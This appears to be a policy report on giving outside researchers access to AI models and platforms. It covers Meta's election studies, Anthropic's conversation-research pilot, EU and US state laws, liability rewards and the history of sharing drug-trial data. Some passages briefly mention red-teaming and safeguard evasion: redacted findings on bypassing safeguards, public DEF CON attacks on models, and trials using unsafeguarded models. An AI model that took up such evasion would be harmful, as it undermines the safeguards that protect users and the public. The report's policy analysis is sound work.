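The team changed what consenting users saw for about three months and surveyed them along the way. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, the team showed some users posts in chronological order and left the rest with the company's algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In another experiment, the team cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for roughly 7,000 of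 some 23,000 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on polarization. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

Meta paid for the research but didn't pay the academics. The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together and registered their plans in advance. The lead academic authors made the final decisions about the text, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics worked with versions that hid users' identities.

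Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. The academics depended on Meta to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked. They couldn't ask for something they didn't know about, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them everything.

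The academics could cite the protections they had secured before anyone saw a result. They needed Meta to run these experiments because only the company could change what people saw in their feeds. When Meta presented the papers as further evidence that its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarization, some of its academic partners publicly disagreed.

Wagner's concern turned out to matter in practice. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, while the experiments were running, to make untrustworthy news less visible. For part of the study, the comparison group had therefore used an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. The original paper had cautioned that its results might not hold at other times, but many readers had assumed they applied to Facebook's normal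 algorithm.

Meta doesn't seem to have interfered with the findings, so the safeguards did what they were designed to do. But they couldn't stop Meta from changing the system during the study, and they gave outsiders no right to run another study.

### What has changed since the Mozilla study

In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers shared no information about how people used their models. That has changed most at Anthropic, whose *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations.

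The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, such as what kind of advice a user wanted. Claude answered these questions for each conversation, and software grouped the answers. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

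Anthropic gave up a good deal of control, since it could review the work only for privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups of answers, depending on the study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers why each time and later released the data they had received.

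Anthropic's program shared several features with the Meta project. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and made the final decision on which data to share. It left out data from business and API customers, whose use may be quite different. The researchers also ran into a version of the problem Wagner described. The results depend heavily on how a question is worded, and Anthropic's staff normally refine their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers had to practise on a public collection of chats, which contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, so some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

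Credit programs have changed less. OpenAI still offers $1,000 for work on public models, and researchers who break its usage policies can still lose their accounts and have to appeal. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to choose researchers and allocate access. Developers have instead built their own vetting systems for security and biology. Previously, they offered little between the ordinary product and a special arrangement.

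### Which tasks a developer could give away

The best argument for in-house control is that a developer knows its systems, suffers much of the damage when something goes wrong, and is the only one that can fix the model. Anthropic's pilot supports the first point, because a broker without access to the tool's inner workings might never have noticed that Oxford's question had failed.

The case for a developer running its own program is strong when research involves unreleased models, private user data or models without safeguards, and also during an attack. Anthropic has run trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them using a version of Claude without safeguards. A developer has good reason to know every participant in a study like that.

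The case for a developer running its own program is weak when the program only gives out credits for public models. Anyone with a bank card can buy the same access, so choosing the recipients does almost nothing for security. The developer can choose which topics to fund, but it gets few of the other gains, because it doesn't work closely with the researchers or get to know them as potential employees. It also has to read the applications. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications a month. At ten minutes each, 2,000 applications would keep two people busy full-time. A developer could hand its credit program to a broker, keep its fellowship, and lose very little.

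Developers already rely on others for part of the vetting. A penetration-testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier can submit an accreditation from CREST, an industry body, instead of its testers' certificates or a sample of their work. A broker could provide the same kind of evidence for academics, who rarely have security accreditations. Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from its pilot data. They failed, which is more reassuring than the same result from Anthropic's own staff would have been.

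A developer that controls the setting can even give access to people it didn't choose. At a public event during the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere let 2,244 people attack their models on secured laptops, through interfaces that didn't ban anyone for forbidden prompts.

Deciding which research deserves deeper access is harder to hand over, because it affects security and the company's reputation. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a proposal by Percy Liang and colleagues for a review board that would recommend projects while the developer kept the final decision. The developer would lose little. If it had to publish its reasons for each refusal, outsiders could see whether it kept turning down the same kind of study. A stricter version would follow the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which a platform can object to a vetted researcher's request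 only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

OpenAI's current cyber terms would block a broker because participants can't share their access with third parties without the company's written consent. OpenAI could easily give that consent, but a nonprofit willing to accept unlimited liability for researchers it doesn't employ would be harder to find.

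## Regulatory credit and liability safe harbors as rewards

Ordinary negligence law gives a developer little protection for using an intermediary, so stronger protection has to come from legislators or regulators, who can offer it as a reward. A regulator can presume that a company with an outside evaluation complies with the rules, reduce its fines for violations, or inspect it less often. A legislature can give the company a defense in lawsuits. Government agencies can favor it when they award contracts, and insurers can charge it lower premiums.

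### When a reward is worth having

A developer gains from a reward if

*expected penalty avoided > cost of access + expected harm from what outsiders find*

The left side is how much less the developer expects to pay in fines or damages if it gives access. The harm on the right includes lost sales and delayed releases, minus whatever the developer gains by fixing a flaw early.

Suppose access costs a developer $4 million a year and carries a 20% chance that outsiders find something that does $30 million of harm. That risk adds an expected $6 million, for a total cost of $10 million. Without access, the developer has a 10% chance of a $300 million fine. The regulator offers to halve the fine for companies that give access. The numbers here and in the variations below are invented.

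| Case | Expected fine without access | Expected fine with access | Saving | Gain or loss after the $10m cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator halves a $300m fine | 10% × $300m = $30m | 10% × $150m = $15m | $15m | Gains $5m |
| Same, but the findings help the regulator build its case | 10% × $300m = $30m | 15% × $150m = $22.5m | $7.5m | Loses $2.5m |
| Same as the first, but the regulator rarely fines anyone | 2% × $300m = $6m | 2% × $150m = $3m | $3m | Loses $7m |
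| Regulator waives a $1m fine entirely | 10% × $1m = $0.1m | $0 | $0.1m | Loses $9.9m |

A regulator can undermine its own offer by using the findings against the developer. In this example, the reward is no longer worth taking once access raises the chance of a fine above about 13%. A small fine is a bigger problem, because waiving it saves the developer no more than the fine itself. Even a developer certain to be fined $1 million wouldn't spend $4 million to avoid it.

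A developer also has a reason to choose the cheapest kind of access that qualifies. If one audit earns the full reduction, a developer that also admits forty academics spends more and gets no further reduction.

### What older schemes achieved

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted perhaps the best-studied scheme of this kind in 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that discovers it has broken an environmental rule can report the violation within 21 days and normally has 60 days to fix it. The EPA waives all of the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness if the company found the problem through a systematic audit or compliance system, and 75% of it otherwise. The company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

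By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported their own violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and often concerned paperwork.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity for what they reported. Regulators don't choose their targets at random, so the facilities they targeted may have had more to report. But the result fits the idea that a waiver appeals most to companies that think the regulator might catch them.

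*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported themselves. Those companies improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they seem to have earned the lighter scrutiny.

In a 2010 study of plants under the Clean Air Act, Short and Toffel found that those that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were also less likely to follow through. A reward for AI developers might likewise attract mostly those that already work with evaluators, and do little to reform careless ones.

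The EPA's policy also gives no credit for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If lawmakers copied that rule for AI, developers would lose their reward for outside evaluation once evaluation became mandatory.

US courts have offered companies a different kind of credit since 1991. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted company starts with a culpability score of 5, which sets its fine at one to two times a base amount. An effective compliance program subtracts 3 points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. If the base were $10 million, the company would pay $4 million to $8 million instead of $10 million to $20 million.

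The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received this credit. That figure understates the reward, because prosecutors also consider compliance programs when they decide whether to charge a company, and companies that aren't charged are never sentenced. But a developer's lawyers would find it hard to put a value on leniency that depends on a prosecutor's judgment.

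Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 comes closer to what AI developers might want. A company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against negligence claims by showing that it followed a written security program based on a recognized standard. The law doesn't require an outside audit. But the company has to prove it met the standard after someone has sued, so it can't be sure in advance that the defense will work. A certificate from an outside evaluator could offer more certainty, if a court had to accept it.

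### What signing the EU Code of Practice earns

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act doesn't require them to use outsiders for this, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does for companies that choose to sign it.

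Before release, signatories have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, which will seldom be true of a new flagship. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

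After release, signatories give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception applies to models that are no riskier. Signatories must also publish criteria for assessing applications, so people the developer hasn't invited should be able to apply.

The Code also contains a researcher safe harbor. A signatory can't retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing its model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

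An academic could benefit from these terms, but only for some studies. The postdoc who wants to know whether fine-tuning makes a model more willing to help with nerve agents is studying a systemic risk, so she could apply to query the model version with the fewest safeguards. But the list of what evaluators get after release doesn't include fine-tuning, so she couldn't run her main experiment unless the developer offered more. The developer also decides how many applicants are enough, and the terms don't stop it from letting an access broker choose them. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for more detailed guidance on outside evaluation in future versions, along with "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators".

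Companies that sign the Code get more predictable demands from the regulator and less paperwork, because the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. However, the law firm Metaverse Law points out that under the Code's terms, adherence doesn't necessarily count as evidence of compliance.

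The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Chambers' *Introduction* to the Code mentions a one-year grace period for signatories. The grace period gave them little extra protection, since the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

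For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. A fine that large can support a real reward, but only if the developer thinks the Commission might impose it. If the developer expects a fine of half the maximum, a 10% chance of being fined is an expected loss of €30 million, and a 2% chance is a loss of only €6 million. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were worried about enforcement. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and said the office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier.

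OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The reward may have persuaded the companies that signed, but some of them already used outside evaluators and had little to change.

### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, offers no comparable reward. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside assessment. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 813* (2026).

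A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This slightly discourages outside evaluation, because a company that promises an evaluator six weeks with each new model and then allows only three may be fined, while one that promises little avoids that risk. The penalty is also so small that, at the costs in the example, California could not persuade a developer to give access even by waiving it completely.

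New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has much the same weaknesses. As amended, it largely follows California's law and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed New York among the states considering yearly third-party audits, but the final law doesn't require them.

Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as enacted. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year and give it the materials it needs. State officials can read the auditor's report, and the public gets a summary. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, so it doesn't give academics a way to study the model.

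### How California's verification bill lost its reward

California lawmakers considered a much larger reward in SB 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess AI systems under state supervision. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom wanted companies to volunteer for certification to a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety and get some protection from liability in return.

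Under the bill's original version, certification would have given a developer an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025). That defense would have defeated a claim even if the person suing proved carelessness, except where the claim was for intentional misconduct.

The bill's author then agreed to replace this defense with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care until someone shows otherwise. That version stalled in 2025, and the governor signed a very different one in September 2026.

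Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over harm caused by its model to cost it an average of $30 million a year. Suppose also that certification still costs it $10 million, including the expected harm to the developer from bad findings. The savings below are guesses.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit does in court | Possible saving | Worth $10m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats every claim except intentional misconduct | 90%, or $27m | Yes |
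| May 2025 | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | 15%, or $4.5m | No |
| Signed in September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence | 3%, or $0.9m | No |

The presumption might have given developers little extra protection, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. Under the amended bill, the plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

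The final law offers even less. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, under which an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety practices, but the law makes it harder for the other side to keep the audit out of the trial. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, but the state has until 2028 to decide how to designate verifiers.

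Even the original version would have done little for a developer worried about dishonest researchers, because its certificates covered particular models. If a researcher used a version without safeguards to hack into a hospital's systems, a certificate for the public version probably wouldn't apply. To encourage research access, a law would have to protect the access program as well as the product.

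Other states are at an earlier stage. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia has ordered a study of verification bodies. Fathom also reported that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot. Bills in the Minnesota Legislature and the Ohio General Assembly (*H. B. No. 628*) would license verification bodies. Citizen Portal reported that a witness at a legislative hearing on these bodies cited a draft bill provision that would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court.

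If each state set its own standard, a developer might have to pay for several certificates to be protected nationwide. BSA, a software industry group, objected to SB 813 partly because it might move California away from international standards. The final law reduces this risk by requiring the state to accept audits prepared for similar rules where practicable.

| Law or bill | Reward for the developer | Terms for outside evaluators | Terms for independent researchers |
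|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Easier proof of compliance; credit when the Commission sets a fine | Signatories must use them, with exceptions | Some access and protection, for systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | None | Developers describe how they use them | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Much the same as California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Yearly audits are compulsory | None |
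| California SB 813 | An audit counts as relevant evidence | The state will designate verifiers | None |

### Protecting developers without excusing harm

The version of SB 813 most likely to persuade developers was also the most likely to leave injured people without compensation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have recovered anything from the company or the developer. The committee also feared that businesses would avoid examining certified products so that nobody could show they knew of a danger.

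This is a strong objection to complete immunity but a weaker one to partial protection. A 2021 Connecticut law protects companies with a recognised cybersecurity program from punitive damages, but people harmed by a breach can still claim compensation. In the example, if punitive damages made up 40% of the developer's expected losses, removing them would save it $12 million, enough to cover the cost of certification without reducing anyone's compensation.

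Protection can also depend on what the developer does with the findings. A developer that ignored an evaluator's warning should lose its protection, because punitive damages exist to deter that behavior. The protection could also end when the developer changes the model enough to make the evaluation out of date.

Brundage and colleagues are wary of broad liability shields, and warn that granting one in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practices couldn't plausibly have prevented. A researcher who deceives a careful broker and uses the model to attack a hospital might fit that description. Injured patients would still need compensation, so a law that protected the developer here should require someone to carry insurance.

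### Lenient reviewers and empty audits

Rewarding certification also gives developers a reason to look for an easy certifier. The Senate committee expected verifiers that compete for business to lower their standards. SB 813 now requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess and bans payments that depend on the result, but a verifier can still take an ordinary fee from the company, which could still influence its assessment. Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid.

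To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation, or have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeat checks were part of the new rules that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. They would be expensive in frontier AI, but a developer would be less likely to seek out a lenient auditor if a second one might contradict the first.

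Even a strict auditor can't prevent box-ticking if the law rewards developers for being audited rather than for acting on the findings. Under SB 813, "the fact that an audit has been performed" is relevant in court, whatever the audit found. The other side can try to obtain the findings, but the developer gets some credit just for having hired an auditor. The EPA's policy is better in this respect because a company has to report a specific violation and fix it to benefit. An AI regulator could similarly reduce a fine only if the developer had responded to each serious finding by a deadline.

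Companies could still seek credit for disclosing minor problems, like the paperwork violations they reported to the EPA. A regulator could respond by giving more credit for disclosing serious dangers. It would also have to keep inspecting companies that earn credit, at least occasionally, since plants kept their promises to the EPA more often under close surveillance.

### Insurance and public contracts

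Insurers and government buyers can reward outside evaluation without limiting anyone's right to sue. An insurer that can't judge a developer's risk will charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse coverage, and an audit gives the insurer something to base a price on.

An insurance discount alone may not be enough to persuade a developer to grant access. If a developer pays $5 million a year for insurance and an audit earns it 20% off, it saves $1 million, a quarter of what access cost in the example. A requirement to have insurance could be much more persuasive. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier companies that bid for contracts to carry explicit coverage for AI risks. If insurers then refused to cover a developer without an audit, the developer could lose the contract.

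They also recommend that governments write audit requirements into their contracts, especially in health and defense. The witness who described the draft presumption also expected schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to prefer verified products, according to Citizen Portal.

Insurance and government purchasing conditions both have limits. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the risks of deploying AI systems better than the more uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also note that some developers don't sell to governments and that a few, such as Safe Superintelligence, give little priority to selling anything for now. A government that badly needs a particular model may also waive its own conditions.

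Insurers have little reason to ask for academic access, because they need to judge one company's risk and may never use a study that takes two years. Public buyers have more reason to ask for it. A health service that plans to use a model for years would want to know whether the model's medical advice changes when a user claims to be a doctor, and whether an update makes this worse. It could require the developer to give access to researchers chosen by a broker, promise not to retaliate against them, and set aside part of the contract's value for the research, such as 1% of a $200 million contract, or $2 million.

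## Why drug companies shared trial data before the law required it

In the 2010s several large drug companies let outside panels decide who could study detailed data from their clinical trials, although no law required or rewarded this. US law already required companies to post summary results of many trials, but researchers wanted patient-level data, the anonymised record of each participant's treatment, test results and side effects. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2023) note in *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* that neither the United States nor the European Union required companies to share such data. A 2025 EU health-data regulation is due to change that around 2030.

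### Paxil, Avandia and Tamiflu

Researchers began pressing for trial data after companies had hidden or misreported results. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, ran at least five trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and adolescents but published only one, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The others didn't show that the drug worked and suggested that it might raise the risk of suicidal behavior. New York's attorney general sued in 2004, and GSK settled by agreeing to post summaries of its trials online.

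In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic drew heavily on that registry to combine the results of 42 trials of GSK's diabetes drug Avandia. They found that people taking Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%), and sales fell sharply. GSK's own long-term trial later found no such increase. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for an independent re-evaluation of that trial, and researchers at Duke University confirmed its findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The re-evaluation helped Avandia's case, but by then few doctors were prescribing the drug.

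The dispute over Roche's flu drug Tamiflu was about access to trial reports. Governments had stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of the drug, relying partly on a company-funded analysis of ten trials, most of them unpublished. In 2009 reviewers from Cochrane, a nonprofit that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the full reports, and Roche took until 2013 to hand them over. In 2014 the reviewers concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. However, a 2015 analysis of patient-level data, paid for with a Roche grant, found that the drug reduced hospital admissions among people who actually had flu.

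### From one company's portal to shared platforms

In July 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to federal charges and pay $3 billion, then the largest payment ever by a drug company. Much of the case concerned illegal marketing, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* also describes hidden data. Prosecutors alleged that GSK had helped publish a misleading article about one Paxil trial and held back data from two others in which the drug had failed. GSK admitted that it hadn't given the FDA some of its safety data on Avandia. It also signed a five-year agreement that, among other things, required it to be transparent about its research.

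Three months later GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, promised to open the company's patient-level data to outside researchers, as CHEManager's *GlaxoSmithKline to Reveal More Drug Secrets* (2012) reported. In January 2013 the charity Sense About Science, the medical journal *BMJ* and others started AllTrials, a campaign for companies to register every trial and publish its full results. The next month GSK became the first drug company to sign up, according to *GSK backs campaign for disclosure of trial data* (2013).

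GSK opened its data portal in May 2013 and had a panel of outside experts, whom it had appointed, review requests. From the start, GSK said it wanted an independent third party to take over, appoint the reviewers and handle data from many companies. In January 2014, it moved its data to a shared website, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR). GSK reported at the time that, by the end of November 2013, the panel had received 16 requests, approved 12 and refused none. The site's other first sponsors were Roche, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and ViiV Healthcare, an HIV company that GSK controls. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, later took over management of the panel.

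By then, Yale University had built a more independent system. In 2011 a medical journal accused researchers funded by the device maker Medtronic of understating the side effects of Infuse, a protein that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. Medtronic gave its Infuse data to the new Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which commissioned two outside teams to analyse every trial, published or not. The teams reported in June 2013, and neither found that Infuse had a clear advantage over an ordinary bone graft. YODA then offered the data to other researchers. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports that only four applied. YODA approved all four, and Medtronic ended the arrangement in 2015 after more than a year without a new request.

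In 2014, Johnson & Johnson greatly expanded YODA's role by letting it make the final decision on every request for data from the company's drug trials. CenterWatch's *Janssen R&D launches novel trial data sharing agreement* describes this as the first time any company had handed all such decisions to a completely independent body.

The industry's main trade groups, PhRMA in the United States and EFPIA in Europe, published joint principles in July 2013. Their members promised to share patient-level data on approved medicines with qualified researchers and to set up review boards made up of people they didn't employ.

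Meanwhile, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, was planning to publish the reports that companies submit with their applications. These reports often exceed 1,000 pages but mostly leave out patient-level data. The agency already released some of them on request. In early 2013 AbbVie and InterMune sued to stop it from releasing reports on their best-known drugs. Rival companies had requested some of these reports. A judge blocked the releases in April, a higher court lifted the block in November, and both companies eventually dropped their cases. The agency adopted its publication policy in 2014 and published the first reports in 2016. It stopped publishing them in 2018 for lack of resources, according to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023). It began a phased restart in late 2023.

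Vivli, a nonprofit platform for sharing data from company and university trials, opened in 2018 with partial funding from PhRMA. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PhRMA-backed data sharing platform looks to engage with CROs, sponsors* (2018) lists GSK, Pfizer and Takeda among Vivli's first 15 members. AbbVie, which had sued the EMA five years earlier, was also among them.

### How a request works

A rheumatologist might want to know whether Johnson & Johnson's arthritis drug Remicade works less well in older patients. She looks through YODA's public list of trials and writes a proposal that sets out her question, the trials she needs, her methods and her team. If a trial isn't on the list, she can ask whether the company could make it available.

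YODA's reviewers judge whether a researcher's proposal has a clear scientific purpose and whether the data could answer the question. Neither the reviewers nor Johnson & Johnson see the researcher's name, university or funder. Johnson & Johnson checks that the data exist and says whether it is already doing a similar analysis. YODA can ask the researcher to revise the proposal, and it publishes the reviews.

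Her university then signs a data-use agreement with Yale. She promises not to try to identify patients, pass on the data or use it for lawsuits or commercial purposes. If she finds a safety problem, she must tell the company, which must by law inform regulators. The agreement lasts a year, and YODA can renew it.

She works in a secure online environment and can take away her results but not the data. Ross and colleagues report that the software sometimes closed and lost people's work, and that some researchers gave up because they lacked the statistical skills to use it. When she finishes, she must make her results public and give YODA a copy of any manuscript before publication. Johnson & Johnson has no say over what she writes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023).

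The process is slow. For proposals that researchers submitted to CSDR in 2021, initial checks took an average of two months, the panel's review one month, the contract 1.4 months and data preparation 0.7 months, according to the site's *Metrics*. Roche, which now shares its data through Vivli, says approval should take two to five months.

### What companies gave up and what they kept

| Decision | Johnson & Johnson with YODA | CSDR | Company-run review |
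|---|---|---|---|
| Which trials are open to requests | Company sets the policy; YODA considers exceptions | Each company | Company |
| Whether a proposal is good science | YODA | Outside panel | Company staff |
| Whether to refuse a sound proposal | YODA | Company can refuse before the panel votes | Company |
| How to anonymise the data | Company | Company | Company |

By August 2018, YODA had not rejected any of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. It had approved 90, researchers had withdrawn eight or let them lapse, and two were awaiting revision. There were no rejections partly because YODA helps applicants fix weak proposals, and 36 of the 100 needed changes. Several of the people who reported these figures worked for Johnson & Johnson or Medtronic, but YODA also posts its decisions publicly.

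Johnson & Johnson had more influence over which trials researchers could request. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the company can't restrict access "for any reason", which is true of requests for trials it has agreed to share. But researchers had also asked about 207 trials that weren't on YODA's list, and 83 of those were unavailable. Common reasons were that the trial was still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier, that regulators hadn't yet approved the drug, and that the trial fell outside the company's policy.

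Other companies set stricter limits on sharing. Modi and colleagues cite research on the trials behind 115 cancer drugs that the FDA approved over ten years. Researchers could not request data from more than half of those trials, or from 90% of the trials for three of the best-selling drugs.

Companies that share data through a platform may keep a veto. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* describes how companies check proposals at CSDR after Wellcome's initial screening and before the panel's review. Companies seem to have seldom used this check to protect themselves from rivals. A conflict of interest or competitive risk stopped only two of the 757 proposals CSDR had received by April 2024. The panel turned down or sent back 91, about one in six of those it decided on.

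In February 2022, Hopkins and colleagues asked 16 drug companies for data from 91 cancer trials that the companies had confirmed were open to requests. After a year they had data from 70. Companies refused 11 of the other 21 because they disliked the planned statistical analysis or thought the study would repeat public information. Company staff made all 11 decisions, although an independent panel could have judged the same questions. Some of the concerns about the statistics may have been reasonable, but a company that sells the drug is badly placed to judge them.

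Companies also control how much information they remove when they anonymise data. In 18 of the 70 trials, they had removed or blurred information about outcomes, such as survival or rare side effects. But two of the five companies that received the most requests provided every trial with all the key information intact. Protecting patients evidently doesn't require such heavy redaction in most cases.

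### Why they joined early

The most obvious reason for GSK to share data was its reputation. When the company joined AllTrials, PMLive's *GSK signs up to AllTrials trial transparency campaign* interpreted the decision as a way to move on from past misconduct, and noted that it put GSK at odds with PhRMA. Medtronic went to Yale within months of the accusations about Infuse. Johnson & Johnson announced its agreement with YODA in January 2014, less than three months after agreeing to pay $2.2 billion to settle US investigations into its marketing of the antipsychotic Risperdal and other drugs.

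But almost every large drug company had been through a scandal, and not all of them responded this way. In 2012, Abbott agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its marketing of an epilepsy drug. AbbVie, which split off from Abbott in January 2013 and took over its prescription drugs, went to court to keep its trial reports confidential. GSK's actions weren't entirely voluntary, since its settlement required more transparency, but it went much further than posting the required results.

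Companies also had reason to act before regulators did. The trade groups announced their principles in July 2013, a month after the EMA released a draft policy for comment. Also in July, *The Guardian* reported on a leaked memo describing the trade groups' strategy against the agency's plans. The strategy included getting patient groups to raise concerns about misuse of the data. The EMA's final policy covered companies' reports and postponed a decision on patient-level data. It's impossible to know whether the agency would have gone further if companies had offered nothing, but their voluntary program at least gave them an alternative to cite.

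AbbVie's behavior suggests that companies were most anxious to avoid releasing data that competitors could use. AbbVie fought the EMA over the release of reports, which a competitor could read and perhaps use to win approval for its own drug elsewhere. But it joined Vivli, where a panel admits researchers to a secure environment, the company knows the purpose of each study, and the data stay where they are.

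Shared costs explain why later members joined CSDR better than they explain what the founders did. GSK built a portal before it had other companies to share it with, and Johnson & Johnson says its secure platform is a considerable expense. Companies that came later could join a system that others had already paid to develop. In *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020), an executive at the Japanese drug company Eisai called joining CSDR the obvious choice because all the processes were already in place.

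Most pressure from journals came too late to have influenced GSK or Johnson & Johnson. The *BMJ* began asking researchers to commit to sharing data from drug trials in 2013, but the main international group of medical editors proposed such a requirement only in 2016, and then adopted a much weaker one. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that since July 2018 authors have had to state whether they will share their data, but they can say no. Funders had more influence on universities. Wellcome and three other funders joined CSDR in 2018 so that the researchers they supported could list trials there.

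Companies usually say they shared trial data because of its scientific value and their duty to patients. Patrick Vallance, then GSK's head of research, said that people who volunteer for trials expect the results to help others. Some studies using shared data have been useful. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum describes a review for the World Health Organization, based partly on YODA data, that informed global guidance on a drug for resistant tuberculosis. But companies could have given the same reasons ten years earlier, so these reasons don't explain why they started sharing when they did.

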